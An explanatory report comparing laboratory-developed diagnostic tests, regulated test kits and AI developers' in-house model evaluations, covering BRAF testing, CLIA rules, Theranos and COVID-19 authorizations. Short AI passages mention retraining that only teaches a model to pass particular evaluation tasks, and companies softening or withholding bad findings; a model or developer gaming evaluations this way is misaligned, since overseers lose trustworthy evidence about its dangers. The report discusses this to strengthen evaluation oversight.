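# Laboratory-developed tests, regulated test kits and in-house AI evaluations

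## What is being compared: in-house tests, test kits and AI evaluations

A laboratory-developed test (LDT) is a diagnostic test that a single clinical laboratory designs, validates and performs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews commercial test kits before companies may sell them, but most LDTs have reached patients without this review, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025) explains. Laboratories, kit makers and regulators have argued about that difference for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a position much like that of the laboratories. They build or adapt tests of what their models can do, run those tests themselves and publish the results. The argument over LDTs therefore provides evidence about what happens when one organization both makes and uses a test, though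 how much of that evidence applies to AI is an open question.

### One mutation, two tests

About half of advanced melanomas carry a mutation in a gene called BRAF. In the most common form, V600E, one changed letter of DNA alters the protein at position 600 and leaves a growth signal permanently on. The drug vemurafenib blocks the altered protein. Cheng, Lopez-Beltran and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular testing for BRAF mutations to inform melanoma treatment decisions*, warn that drugs of this type may make a tumour grow faster if it lacks the mutation. A patient with a false negative result can therefore miss out on a useful drug, while one with a false positive may receive a drug that speeds the tumour's growth.

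A hospital can buy a kit that looks for the V600E mutation. In August 2011 the FDA approved one, the cobas 4800 BRAF V600 Mutation Test, only for detecting V600E in DNA from preserved melanoma tissue, to help choose patients for vemurafenib. A technician extracts DNA from a thin slice of tumour and dilutes it to a fixed concentration. A machine then copies the relevant stretch of the gene repeatedly, while one fluorescent probe lights up for the normal sequence and another for the mutant. The software records the copying cycle at which each signal starts to rise sharply. According to the FDA's summary of the evidence, which Innolitics reproduces online, the software normally reports "Mutation Detected" if the mutant signal starts this rise between cycles 21 and 43 in a valid run. The manufacturer sets the cut-off, and the laboratory sees the reported result but not the cycle numbers.

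Vanderbilt University's molecular diagnostics laboratory began testing for the same mutation in routine care thirteen months before that approval. *Routine Multiplex Mutational Profiling of Melanomas Enables Enrollment in Genotype-Driven Therapeutic Trials* (Lovly, Dahlman and colleagues, 2012) describes how the team adapted an existing method to look for 43 mutations in six genes at once, including V600E. The method shows each DNA letter as a coloured peak on a chart. The team set their own cut-off, counting a mutation if its peak reached 10% of the height of the normal peak beside it. They counted a smaller peak only if it reached three times the background signal. They then tried the method on 16 cell lines with known mutations, 24 frozen tumours and 18 preserved tissue samples, seven of which had known answers hidden from the testers. The results matched every known answer, and direct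 sequencing confirmed every mutation found in the frozen tumours.

The two tests have similar sensitivity. The kit can detect V600E when 5% of the gene copies in a sample carry it, and Vanderbilt's method could detect mutations at about 6%. The in-house test also distinguishes V600E from similar mutations, which the kit does not do reliably. Vanderbilt was not unusual in building its own test. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey of laboratories that test for BRAF mutations, in which 100 of 107 usable reports described only in-house procedures.

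### The terms

The two sides of the legal dispute define an LDT differently. *Regulation of laboratory-developed tests and in-house in vitro diagnostic medical devices* (Kahles, Volckmar and colleagues, 2025) compares their definitions. The FDA considers an LDT a device that a laboratory happens to manufacture, while the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, calls LDTs "procedures" and counts them as services. This difference in wording later decided a court case. A test kit is easier to define. The court, quoted by Papagiannopoulos in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, described it as a set of "tangible articles packaged as a product for commercial distribution".

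Laboratories often buy a kit and change how they use it, which in regulatory terms makes the test an LDT. *Comparison of laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved assays* (2018) found that most laboratories using approved kits for three cancer genes had done so. Kirby and Arnaout (2026) give an everyday example in *Why are we doing this alone?*. The FDA has cleared a rapid herpes test for swabs of visible sores, but newborns can shed the virus without sores, so a hospital that wants to screen them has to use the test outside its cleared purpose.

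Analytical validity is how accurately and reliably a test measures what it is built to measure. *cobas® 4800 BRAF V600 Mutation Test*, the label for Roche Molecular Systems' test kit, reports a study in which two operators at each of three outside sites used the kit on a panel of eight samples. Every valid run gave the right answer for seven of the samples. The eighth was close to the detection limit, and 162 of 180 runs got it right.

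An accuracy study needs a trusted answer to compare with, and that answer can be wrong. When Roche compared its kit with an older sequencing method on 449 tumours, the kit was positive for 216 of the 222 in which sequencing found the V600E mutation, and for 35 of the other 227. Of those 35, 25 carried a closely related mutation, V600K, and eight looked normal under sequencing. But sequencing misses mutations present in fewer than about a fifth of the gene copies, and a third method found the mutation in some of the tumours that sequencing had called negative. Some of the disagreement was therefore probably due to errors in the sequencing rather than the kit.

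Clinical validity is how accurately a result indicates the condition or outcome that doctors use it to judge. *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* describes it as the ability to separate patients into groups with different biology or different outcomes. The main evidence for the BRAF kit came from a trial of 675 patients, all of whom had tested positive. At the time of analysis, 78 of the 337 patients given vemurafenib had died, compared with 121 of the 338 given an older chemotherapy. The trial provides good evidence about positive results but, as the kit's label states, none about negative results, because patients who tested negative could not enrol.

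A test can have the first kind of validity without the second. Kirby and Arnaout give the example of cytomegalovirus, a common virus that can damage the lungs of people with weak immune systems. A laboratory can measure the virus's DNA in lung fluid, but researchers have not firmly established what level predicts significant lung disease.

In proficiency testing, an approved outside body sends each laboratory samples whose contents the laboratory does not know, then grades the answers it reports, as the Louisiana Department of Health's *Proficiency Testing* describes. The College of American Pathologists runs one such programme; for BRAF, *Comparison of laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved assays* drew on 2,524 responses to 14 samples. The rules are meant to ensure that the grade reflects the laboratory's ordinary work. Under *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*, from the Centers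 for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories, staff must treat the samples like patients' specimens. CMS's *Proficiency Testing Programs* adds that they may not run a sample repeatedly unless they do the same for patients. A perfect grade does not establish clinical validity, since a laboratory could identify all 14 samples correctly with a test whose result was useless for choosing a treatment.

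### What an AI evaluation consists of

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks under stated conditions, scores the responses, and uses the score to support a claim. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur break into computer networks. For the tasks, the developer assembles 100 practice targets, each with a hidden password that only a successful intruder can read.

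A bare language model can only produce text, so the developer connects it to a harness, which is the software, tools and prompts it uses to attempt the tasks. The harness might include a command line, a way to keep notes and a limit on running time. A model that fails with one harness may succeed with a better one. Clinical laboratories have a similar problem. *FDA oversight of NSIGHT genomic research* points out that a laboratory's own validation holds only for its staff, equipment and patients.

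The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.2, one try gives 20% and ten tries give 89%. But if the 20% is an average over 20 easy targets that the model always breaks and 80 that it never breaks, ten tries still give 20%. The single-try score therefore doesn't determine the ten-try score, and readers can't interpret a published score without knowing how many attempts it allowed. The right number of attempts depends on the use, because an attacker can usually try again, while a patient who asks a medical question once gets one answer.

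Scoring is simple in this example because the model either produces the password or does not. To score an essay or medical advice, the developer needs human graders or a second model working from a marking guide, and both make errors.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold. It might decide in advance that a score below 30 means it can release the model without extra safeguards. A model that solved 22 of 100 practice targets would fall below that threshold. To conclude from this measurement that the model does not materially help amateurs attack real networks, the developer needs evidence that the practice targets resemble real ones and that 30 is a sensible threshold.

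Psychologists call the underlying property construct validity, meaning that an assessment measures what it is supposed to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists the decisions that can undermine it, including which capability to test, how to translate it into tasks and which metric to use. The paper also notes that existing analyses find the validity of most AI benchmarks (published, reusable task sets) underdeveloped. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) graded 56 medical benchmarks for language models on several criteria, including whether anyone had related the scores to performance in real clinical use, which is a direct check of validity. It also looked at repeatability, which is closer to analytical validity. About 30% of the benchmarks gave an average and a spread over several runs but no formal statistical test of the differences between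 models.

### How the two fields correspond

| Diagnostic testing | Melanoma example | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Vanderbilt's mutation test | Evaluation: tasks, harness and scoring rule |
| Specimen | Slice of preserved tumour | Model, in one particular version |
| Laboratory | Vanderbilt's diagnostics laboratory | Whoever runs the evaluation |
| Cut-off | Mutant peak at 10% of the normal peak | Threshold score |
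| Treatment decision | Whether to give vemurafenib | Release or safety decision |

Few authors have drawn this comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in Laboratory Medicine* comes close. It argues that clinical laboratories, with their experience of validation and proficiency testing, are well suited to help oversee AI in health care, but it covers medical AI, not developers' tests of their own general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) looks to other industries for lessons and mentions financial auditors and consumer product testing laboratories among its precedents. The pairings in the table are therefore a working analogy, which this report tests against the history that follows.

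The comparison is inexact in at least two places. The table has no row for the patient, who in medicine both supplies the specimen and is affected by the decision. An AI model is a product, and the consequences of releasing it fall on users and bystanders. There is also no obvious AI counterpart to proficiency testing, which grades laboratories using specimens whose contents the organizers already know. A public benchmark that many developers run looks similar, but it grades the models rather than the evaluators. The closest equivalent would be to send several evaluators the same model with known abilities and compare what they report.

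### Who built it, who ran it, who checked it

Complaints about in-house testing in both fields tend not to distinguish between who built the test, who ran it, and who checked that it measures what its users claim. Brundage and colleagues write of companies "checking their own homework", a phrase that could cover all three.

Roche built the BRAF kit, and hospitals run it. Roche also gathered much of the evidence that it works, though partly through others. *Comparison of Testing Methods for the Detection of BRAF V600E Mutations* (Lopez-Rios, Angulo and colleagues, 2013) reports a validation in two outside laboratories before approval, and its co-authors include Roche employees. The FDA then reviewed the evidence. At Vanderbilt, essentially one group built, validated and put into service its own test, with some help from outside collaborators. The FDA relied on a similar distinction when it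 defended its authority in court. By Papagiannopoulos's account, it argued that laboratory law governs how well laboratories perform tests, while device law governs how manufacturers design them.

In AI, too, a tester's independence is separate from a test's validity, although people often assume that a result is sound if an outsider produced it. An outside evaluator, meaning one independent of the developer, may run a task set that nobody has validated. A developer may get an informative score by running a standardized evaluation instrument, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed procedure that another body maintains and has validated. Independence guards against a tester who biases the result, but validation is still needed to guard against a result that doesn't mean what it seems to. Brundage and colleagues want auditors who are free of commercial influence and can also set their own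 metrics and protect the validity of the evaluation, whereas today auditors may be left to confirm a method that the company has picked.

The AI case is also harder because developers test their own products, whereas clinical laboratories test other people's specimens. Vanderbilt had reason to want its test to look good, but no obvious stake in whether a given tumour carried V600E. An AI developer has a stake in both the test and the result, because an alarming score may delay the release of its model. A similar conflict can arise in medicine. Hoffmann-La Roche sponsored the vemurafenib trial while its sister company made the kit, so each positive result was also a possible sale of the drug. In that case, however, the kit needed FDA approval before it could be sold.

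The developer can also change the specimen, which here is the model. If a model scores badly, the developer can retrain it and test it again. Retraining may remove the danger, or may only teach the model to do well on those particular tasks. Outsiders would need to know how the developer ran each evaluation to tell which had happened. Brundage and colleagues report that public information rarely includes the precise conditions or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings.

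## 1976 to 2009: two laws and two sets of requirements

The difference in treatment between kits and in-house tests goes back to 1976, when Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments. These gave the FDA a full system for regulating medical devices, and their definition of a device included an "in vitro reagent", a substance for testing samples outside the body. The FDA applied the system to companies that sold test kits and mostly left laboratories alone. It seems never to have formally decided on this policy, which "developed as a matter of practice", according to its *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024). Lawyers call this enforcement discretion, meaning that an agency chooses not to apply rules it says it has the power to apply.

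The choice suited the tests of the time. Papagiannopoulos writes that a single hospital laboratory typically made and used such a test, by hand and in small numbers. In a later reply to a petition, the FDA added that these tests were either fairly simple and well understood or intended for rare diseases, and that the pathologist and the treating doctor worked in the same institution. A doctor who doubted a result could ask the person who had produced it. The FDA's power to regulate these tests, which it was declining to use, remained in dispute. The agency says it has claimed this power since 1977, but the court that struck down its 2024 rule found no such claim before 1992.

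### What the FDA requires of a kit

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, which for a diagnostic test means the harm a wrong result could do. *Regulation of Clinical Tests* (Sarata and Johnson, 2014) reports that about half of diagnostic products are in class I, 42% in class II and 8% in class III. A test for the hormone that triggers ovulation is in class I, because a false result may delay a pregnancy but is unlikely to injure anyone. A blood sodium test is in class II, because a doctor who acts on a wrong sodium level can endanger the patient's life. Hepatitis C tests were in class III at the time of the report, because a patient with a false negative may go untreated until the liver fails, and may meanwhile infect other people.

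Most class I tests need no FDA review before sale. For most class II tests, the maker files a notification called a 510(k) and has to show that the test is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA has 90 days to review the notification. Class III tests need premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide reasonable assurance that the test is safe and effective, usually from clinical studies. The FDA has 180 days to review these applications. New tests with no equivalent on the market start in class III by law, but some can use an alternative process called "de novo".

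The FDA's two main review routes check clinical validity very differently. Premarket approval usually requires new evidence from patients. In a 510(k), the maker compares the new test's performance with an older test's and usually needs no clinical data on safety and effectiveness. The reasoning is that a new test must be useful if it performs as well as a useful older one, which works only if someone has established that the older test is useful.

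Once a kit is on sale, its maker must still follow rules on manufacturing and labelling and report any harm. According to Sarata and Johnson, the maker also needs FDA clearance or approval for later modifications.

### What CLIA requires of a laboratory

In 1988 Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), largely out of concern about Pap smears, in which a technician checks cervical cells under a microscope for signs of cancer. The accuracy of a Pap smear depends on the person reading the slide, so it made sense to regulate laboratories rather than products. The law covers any laboratory that examines human samples to provide medical information. CMS, then called the Health Care Financing Administration, runs the system, except in New York and Washington, whose own rules are at least as strict.

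A laboratory's duties depend on how complex its tests are. Laboratories that run only the simplest tests are exempt from most of the requirements. AACC, a professional society for laboratory medicine, notes that all LDTs count as high complexity, the strictest category. A laboratory that develops and runs such tests must have a director who is a licensed physician or holds a doctorate in a relevant science. It must also accept regular inspections, although a new laboratory can start testing on a registration certificate before the first one, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Laboratory Requirements*. Private accreditation bodies may inspect in the government's place. CMS checks their work by having a sample of the same laboratories inspected again and calculating how often the private inspectors missed a serious breach.

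Laboratories also undergo proficiency testing several times a year. A laboratory fails the programme if it falls short on the same substance in two consecutive rounds or in two out of three. CMS can suspend, limit or revoke the certificates of laboratories that break the rules.

But the regulations require proficiency testing only in listed fields, and genetics is not one of them. An advisory committee recommended adding it, but CMS declined. According to Sarata and Johnson, its reasons included a possible shortage of suitable samples for many genetic tests and too little data to judge the tests' clinical validity. Most genetic tests were LDTs, so many tests that had no FDA review also had no compulsory outside check on their results.

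### Verifying a kit and establishing a test

Section 493.1253 of the CLIA regulations, whose present wording dates from 2003, sets out what a laboratory must do before it reports the first patient result from a new test. It distinguishes two cases (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015).

A laboratory that introduces an FDA-cleared or approved kit unchanged must verify the maker's claims. It must show that it can match the maker's figures for accuracy, precision (how closely repeated runs agree) and the range over which readings can be trusted. It must also check that the maker's normal values suit its own patients.

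If the laboratory modifies a kit or builds its own test, it must establish all of those figures itself. It must also find the smallest amount the test can detect, check whether other substances in the sample interfere, and measure any other characteristic on which the test's performance depends.

The second list is longer, but the bigger difference is who sets the target. A laboratory that verifies a kit has to reach the manufacturer's published figures, while one that establishes its own test measures the test's performance and uses the results as the specification. Section 493.1253 sets no minimum accuracy or number of samples, so much depends on the director's judgement and on how an inspector later judges the records. Neither list includes clinical validity.

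A developer that runs a published AI benchmark through its own harness has altered the test, much as a laboratory does when it modifies a kit. If the rule in section 493.1253 applied to AI, earlier evidence about the benchmark would no longer be enough, and the developer would have to show how well the altered version performs.

### One assay, two routes

Suppose a hospital laboratory finds a protein whose level in the blood seems to rise before the body rejects a transplanted kidney, and builds a test to measure it. No similar test is on the market.

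A company that wanted to sell the assay as a kit would probably need premarket approval. It would first study how accurately the kit measures the protein, then follow transplant patients to see whether those with high readings later rejected their kidneys more often than others. It would send both sets of results to the FDA. Hospitals could buy the kit only after approval, and each would verify it before using it on patients.

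The laboratory that invented the assay could begin much sooner. Its staff would measure samples with known amounts of the protein, repeat the runs, check for interfering substances and write up the findings. Once the director had signed and dated the procedure, the laboratory could report patients' results to doctors. CLIA does not require it to follow any patients to find out whether the protein predicts rejection.

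| | Kit with premarket approval | In-house test under CLIA |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the assay measures the protein | Maker's studies, then a check by each laboratory | The laboratory's own study |
| Evidence that the protein predicts rejection | Usually a clinical study | None required |
| Who must see the evidence before the first patient result | FDA reviewers | The laboratory's own staff and director |
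| Who may see it later | Buyers, through the label; FDA inspectors | CLIA inspectors |
| If someone changes the assay | Maker returns to the FDA | Laboratory establishes performance again |

The table gives the federal minimum, and many laboratories do more. Kahles and colleagues note that New York State and some accreditation bodies may require a review of clinical validity. Laboratories can also publish their evidence voluntarily, as Vanderbilt did with its melanoma test. But a doctor who received a result from an unfamiliar laboratory could not easily tell whether the laboratory had done only the minimum or much more.

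### The "home brew" dispute of 1992

In August 1992 the FDA circulated a draft policy on diagnostic products that companies sold "for research only" but laboratories used on patients. In a paragraph on the fourth page, the FDA stated that laboratories had also been making their own "home brew" tests, and that it would treat these like any other unapproved device.

The law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, which represented laboratories, asked the FDA to drop the paragraph. Its *Citizen Petition* (1992) contains most of the arguments that laboratories would use for the next three decades. The firm argued that an in-house test is a service and never enters commercial distribution, the condition that brings a device under the approval rules. It also pointed out that the new CLIA regulations set special quality requirements for tests without FDA approval, and argued in effect that these would be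 unnecessary if every such test needed approval anyway. The FDA eventually answered by distinguishing between performing a test and designing one, but in 2025 a court preferred the laboratories' reading.

The firm also had practical objections. The FDA already expected CLIA to bring between 3,000 and 9,000 applications from kit makers on top of about 1,000 in a normal year, and had admitted that it might struggle to handle them. It had also given laboratories only 28 days to comment, and had not defined "home brew" or explained the change. The FDA never finalized the policy. It had now publicly claimed power over such tests but, according to Papagiannopoulos, told laboratories that it had no plans to use that power routinely.

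### The case for leaving laboratories alone

The petition's strongest argument was about patients' access to tests. Companies do not make kits for everything that doctors need to measure. When they do, years can pass between the first medical demand and FDA clearance, and until then an in-house test may be the only one available. Vanderbilt's melanoma test filled such a gap. A kit for a rare condition may never be made, because gathering evidence for the FDA would cost more than the maker could earn from so few patients. Hyman, Phelps & McNamara called tests for these conditions "orphan tests". In an outbreak of a new disease, public health laboratories cannot wait even weeks for a test. The firm added that many commercial kits had begun as in-house tests, so restricting laboratories would eventually leave kit makers with fewer ideas.

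The FDA accepted much of this. In 1996 it acknowledged that in-house testing could quickly provide new and highly specialized tests, sometimes for rare diseases.

Mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Testing for them is a favourite example of a test that laboratories developed in-house and that became part of standard care. Direct evidence about what a particular mutation means for a healthy woman takes years to collect, because she may not develop cancer until many years after the test, if she ever does. Requiring all of that evidence in advance would have kept a valuable test from women who could have acted on the results, but without it some women might make serious decisions, including whether to have preventive surgery, based on a poorly measured risk.

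These arguments justify exempting tests that meet a need no kit meets. The FDA's policy was much broader. It depended on where a test was made and used, so it also covered in-house tests for common diseases and tests that competed directly with approved kits. The firm wrote that the practice "has worked well" and cited its decades of use as support, but gave no data on how often in-house tests were wrong.

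### Regulating the ingredients

The FDA next moved to regulate what laboratories bought. An in-house test usually has an active ingredient, such as an antibody that sticks to one protein or a piece of DNA that matches one gene. The agency called these ingredients "analyte specific reagents" (an analyte is the substance a test measures). The FDA's *Medical Devices; Classification/Reclassification; Restricted Devices; Analyte Specific Reagents* (1996) explained the agency's concern that suppliers were selling the ingredients with almost no regulation, that their quality was unpredictable, and that laboratories were using them to build tests for cancer and infections. Groups representing laboratories and industry broadly supported the plan, in contrast to their reaction four years earlier.

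The FDA (1997) published the final rule in November of that year, and it took effect a year later. The rule put most of these reagents in class I, with no review before sale, but kept stricter requirements for a few, such as those for HIV and tuberculosis tests. Suppliers had to register, follow manufacturing standards and report harm. They could sell reagents for clinical use only to laboratories qualified for high-complexity testing, and could make no claims about how well a test using the reagent would perform. The laboratory was responsible for determining the test's performance. It also had to print a notice on each result stating that it had developed the test and determined its performance, and that the FDA had not cleared or approved the test. The FDA's *Analyte Specific Reagents; Small Entity Compliance Guidance* (2003) gives the wording of this notice.

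Shapiro and Prebula, in *FDA's Regulation of Analyte-Specific Reagents*, call the rule confusing and at times counterintuitive because it covers the materials but not the tests. A pure antibody makes a test more consistent from month to month, but its purity is no evidence that the laboratory chose a sensible cut-off or that the protein is related to the disease. The notice accurately told doctors that a review was missing, but it didn't help them judge the test.

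In the 1996 proposal, the FDA wrote that it might later consider further controls on the tests themselves, particularly as testing for genes linked to cancer and dementia became more common. The options ranged from full premarket review to having third parties evaluate a test's analytical or clinical performance. The FDA's advisory panel had wanted tighter control of reagents for human genetic tests immediately, but the agency thought this was too broad.

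### From hospital service to national business

An LDT has to stay in one laboratory, but the samples can come from elsewhere. A company could set up a single laboratory, advertise its test to doctors across the country and have them send in blood or tissue. The test would still count as an LDT, even though it was sold nationally and lacked the old safeguard of a pathologist and a doctor who worked in the same building.

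Automation and advances in genetics made such large operations practical. According to Sarata and Johnson, FDA officials said at a public meeting in 2010 that commercial laboratories and biotechnology companies were developing a high proportion of the tests, and that some marketed them aggressively to doctors over the internet. The officials also said that investors favoured companies that took the LDT route, because it avoided the cost and delay of FDA review. A kit maker that had paid for that review might have to compete with a laboratory that had not. The officials were arguing for more regulation, which may have influenced their account. Precise figures were hard to get because the FDA did not require laboratories to register their tests.

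From 1997, a series of expert groups advising the government questioned whether the FDA should keep leaving LDTs alone. One of them, a committee advising the health secretary, recommended in 2000 that the FDA review all new genetic tests that had moved beyond basic research.

### Tests that compute a score

In 2006 the FDA tried to end its hands-off policy for one type of LDT. The type has an unwieldy name, "in vitro diagnostic multivariate index assay", but the idea is simple. The laboratory measures several things in a sample, puts the values through a formula and reports a single number or category. A test of this kind might measure the activity of 20 genes in a tumour, *x*₁ to *x*₂₀, and compute a score for the chance that the cancer will return:

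*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

The developer chooses the weights, *w*₁ to *w*₂₀, by looking for a pattern in past patients whose outcomes are known. With many genes to choose from and few patients, some formula will fit the past cases well by chance and then fail on new ones. The developer can check for this only by freezing the formula and testing it on patients whose data were not used to create it.

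CLIA's requirements do little to catch such a mistake. A laboratory could measure all 20 genes perfectly and still report a meaningless score. The doctor would also struggle to notice. A doctor can compare a strange sodium reading with the patient's condition or have another laboratory repeat the test, but can do neither with any confidence for a score of 31 from a secret formula. The FDA's definition addressed this problem by covering tests whose result the user could not independently derive or verify. In a second draft in 2007, which Sarata and Johnson quote, the agency worried that patients were relying on high-risk tests of this type for critical decisions. The FDA had not made sure that these tests were clinically validated, and doctors had no way to do so.

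Someone reading an AI developer's published score is in much the same position as that doctor if the developer keeps the tasks, the harness or the scoring rule private.

The drafts drew strong support and intense criticism. The FDA never finalized them, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2010 the agency announced a much larger plan, to regulate all LDTs.

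## 2010 to 2023: failed reforms, harmful tests and the pandemic

The FDA held a public meeting in July 2010 on its plan to regulate all LDTs. In 2012, Congress passed a law that required the agency to give at least 60 days' notice before issuing any guidance on LDTs, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA gave notice in July 2014 and published its draft guidance that October, more than four years after the meeting.

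The draft divided in-house tests by risk. Some would stay exempt from all device rules. For others, laboratories would have to tell the FDA that the tests existed and report any harm. The riskiest tests would also need premarket review and have to meet the FDA's manufacturing standards. Papagiannopoulos notes that the FDA meant to phase in these requirements over nine years.

More than 300 sets of comments followed. Patient groups, cancer specialists, kit makers, drug companies and insurers mostly supported the plan, while hospital laboratories, academic medical centres and laboratory societies mostly opposed it. Supporters worried that no independent body was checking clinical validity. Opponents expected higher costs, slower innovation and fewer tests for patients. Both sides had money at stake, since kit makers wanted the laboratories they competed with to bear the same costs they did.

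### Twenty problem tests

The FDA had little systematic evidence of harm from LDTs, because laboratories did not have to report it. On November 16, 2015, shortly before a House hearing on the subject, the agency published 20 case studies of LDTs that had harmed or might have harmed patients. *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory-Developed Tests* (Sachs, 2015) suggests that the timing was partly a response to questions at an earlier hearing about whether such harm existed. Within a month, the Association for Molecular Pathology responded with *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015), which disputes most of the cases one by one.

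OvaSure was a blood test meant to find ovarian cancer early. The FDA objected that nobody had validated it for this use and that the laboratory had inflated its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. That share depends on both the test and how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose a test detects 95% of ovarian cancers and wrongly flags 0.6% of healthy women. In a study where half the women have cancer, more than 99% of positive results are correct. But among 100,000 women of whom 40 have cancer, the same test finds 38 cancers and wrongly flags about 600 healthy women, so only about 6% of positive results are correct. A laboratory that advertises the first figure to women in the general population misleads them. According to the FDA's *Discussion Paper on Laboratory Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2017), some women had unnecessary major surgery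 before anyone showed that the ovarian screening tests they had taken did not work. The Association for Molecular Pathology agreed that OvaSure lacked validity.

Another test used a variant in the KIF6 gene to predict a patient's risk of heart disease and response to statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A laboratory can read a gene variant very accurately, but the FDA found no association between this variant and heart disease, so the test failed on clinical validity. The Association for Molecular Pathology replied that a modernized CLIA, with outside experts, would assess such tests properly, which implies that the existing CLIA did not.

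The third example is more debatable. A laboratory at Dartmouth tested patients for whooping cough by copying traces of bacterial DNA until there was enough to detect. The FDA wrote that false positives had led doctors to declare an outbreak that was not happening. The Association for Molecular Pathology answered that the College of American Pathologists had reviewed the laboratory's validation data and found the test sound, and that the doctors had misinterpreted the results. Both accounts may be partly right, because a very sensitive test can perform well in validation and still mislead doctors who treat every positive result as proof of disease. FDA review could not have controlled how the doctors used the results, but it might have required the laboratory to explain more clearly what a positive result meant.

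The association concluded that FDA oversight might have prevented harm in only a few of the 20 cases. It wrote that one of the tests was never sold in the United States and that another, from Duke University, was used only in research. In a third case, a laboratory had calibrated its vitamin D test badly, the kind of operating error CLIA exists to catch. The association represents people who build in-house tests and later sued to block the FDA's rule, but its objection has some merit. The FDA's list mixed badly designed tests, which premarket review might have stopped, with sound tests that people ran or used badly.

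Some members of Congress also criticized the FDA for producing only 20 examples, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *FDA concerned over lab test loophole*.

### Theranos

The much more famous case of Theranos was becoming public at the same time. The California company sold blood tests that needed only a few drops from a fingertip, and from 2013 it offered them in Walgreens pharmacies. Its own device, the Edison, ran about a dozen of the more than 200 types of test the company offered. Theranos ran the others on commercial analysers, some of which it had altered to accept diluted finger-prick samples. Because it used the Edison and the altered machines only in its own laboratories, it could offer these tests as LDTs. By the end of 2015 the FDA had cleared only one of the company's tests, for herpes.

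That left CLIA inspection as the main outside check. A state inspector visited in 2013 but did not see the room where the Edisons were, according to *Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company. CMS inspectors examined the company's laboratory in Newark, California, in autumn 2015. In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that problems with its blood testing there put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The inspectors had also found that Edisons often failed the laboratory's own quality checks. Theranos then voided two years of Edison results, and in July 2016 CMS announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate.

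*Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd et al., 2016) independently compared Theranos with two large conventional laboratory companies. Sixty healthy adults bought the same 22 measurements from all three. Theranos reported values outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the other two, and its cholesterol results did not match theirs. The study had no trusted reference value for each person, so it could not determine which company was right about any particular result. But Theranos still needed to explain why its results differed systematically from those of two competitors, and FDA reviewers would normally have asked for this kind of comparison before the first sale.

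Regulators used CLIA to stop the laboratory, but only after it had been reporting results to the public for more than two years. The case is weaker evidence about ordinary hospital laboratories, because a jury later convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. It is still a standard argument for stricter rules. For example, *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* (Sundling, 2026) opens with Theranos and urges the public to oppose loosening CLIA.

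### A smaller plan, 2016 to 2017

None of this persuaded Congress to let the FDA proceed. In 2016 the House Appropriations Committee directed the agency to "suspend further efforts to finalize" its draft and to work with Congress on a new law, as Papagiannopoulos recounts. In November the FDA announced it would delay the final version. Two months later it published the discussion paper, which had no legal force and described a compromise the agency thought might work.

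The compromise gave laboratories much of what they wanted. It would exempt nearly all existing LDTs from every requirement except reporting serious harm and malfunctions. With far fewer tests to review, the FDA could complete the change in four years instead of nine. New tests would also not need premarket review if they were low-risk, were for rare diseases, or used traditional manual methods. If no approved kit existed, a laboratory could start using a new test and apply for review up to 90 days later. The FDA could still act against any test that lacked evidence of validity, was promoted deceptively, or was likely to cause serious harm.

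The exemption for existing tests was politically convenient but hard to justify on safety grounds, because a test like the one for KIF6 could have stayed in use until FDA staff noticed the problem and built a case against it.

By this time, according to the FDA, several laboratory groups had accepted the need for some independent premarket review and for attention to clinical validity. The main disagreement was over whether the FDA, CMS or both should be in charge. The FDA argued that a system run by CMS alone would be confusing, because responsibility for a test would pass from one agency to the other whenever a laboratory modified a kit.

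The paper also describes New York State's existing premarket review, which many LDTs must pass before a laboratory can run them in the state or on samples from it. The state's health department had reviewed more than 11,000 new and modified LDTs in ten years, which the FDA understood to be perhaps half of all such tests in the country. This makes it harder to argue that in-house testing could not continue under premarket review, although a state programme that laboratories already know may be less burdensome than the FDA's.

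### COVID-19 as a natural experiment

The FDA's hands-off policy did not apply in declared emergencies. On February 4, 2020, the US health secretary declared that the new coronavirus justified the emergency use of diagnostic tests. After that, a laboratory needed an emergency use authorization (EUA) from the FDA before it could use its own COVID-19 test on patients. The declaration therefore made the rules for in-house tests stricter at a time when speed was critical. Many laboratories did not know they needed an EUA, according to the Congressional Research Service.

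An EUA is easier to get than ordinary approval because the FDA needs only a reasonable belief that a test may be effective, rather than reasonable assurance that it is. Two FDA officials, Shuren and Stenzel, explain the process in *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* (2020). A laboratory's application ran to about 40 pages, compared with about 1,000 for full approval. At first, laboratories could also validate their tests on human specimens with added viral material, although these predict real performance less well than samples from infected patients do.

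The first test the FDA authorized came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The FDA expected it to meet the country's early needs, but the health department's inspector general found that many laboratories could not use it for weeks, when no other test was authorized (HHS OIG, 2022). The FDA was slow to realize how little testing was happening, partly because it had limited contact with the public health laboratories that were trying to use the test.

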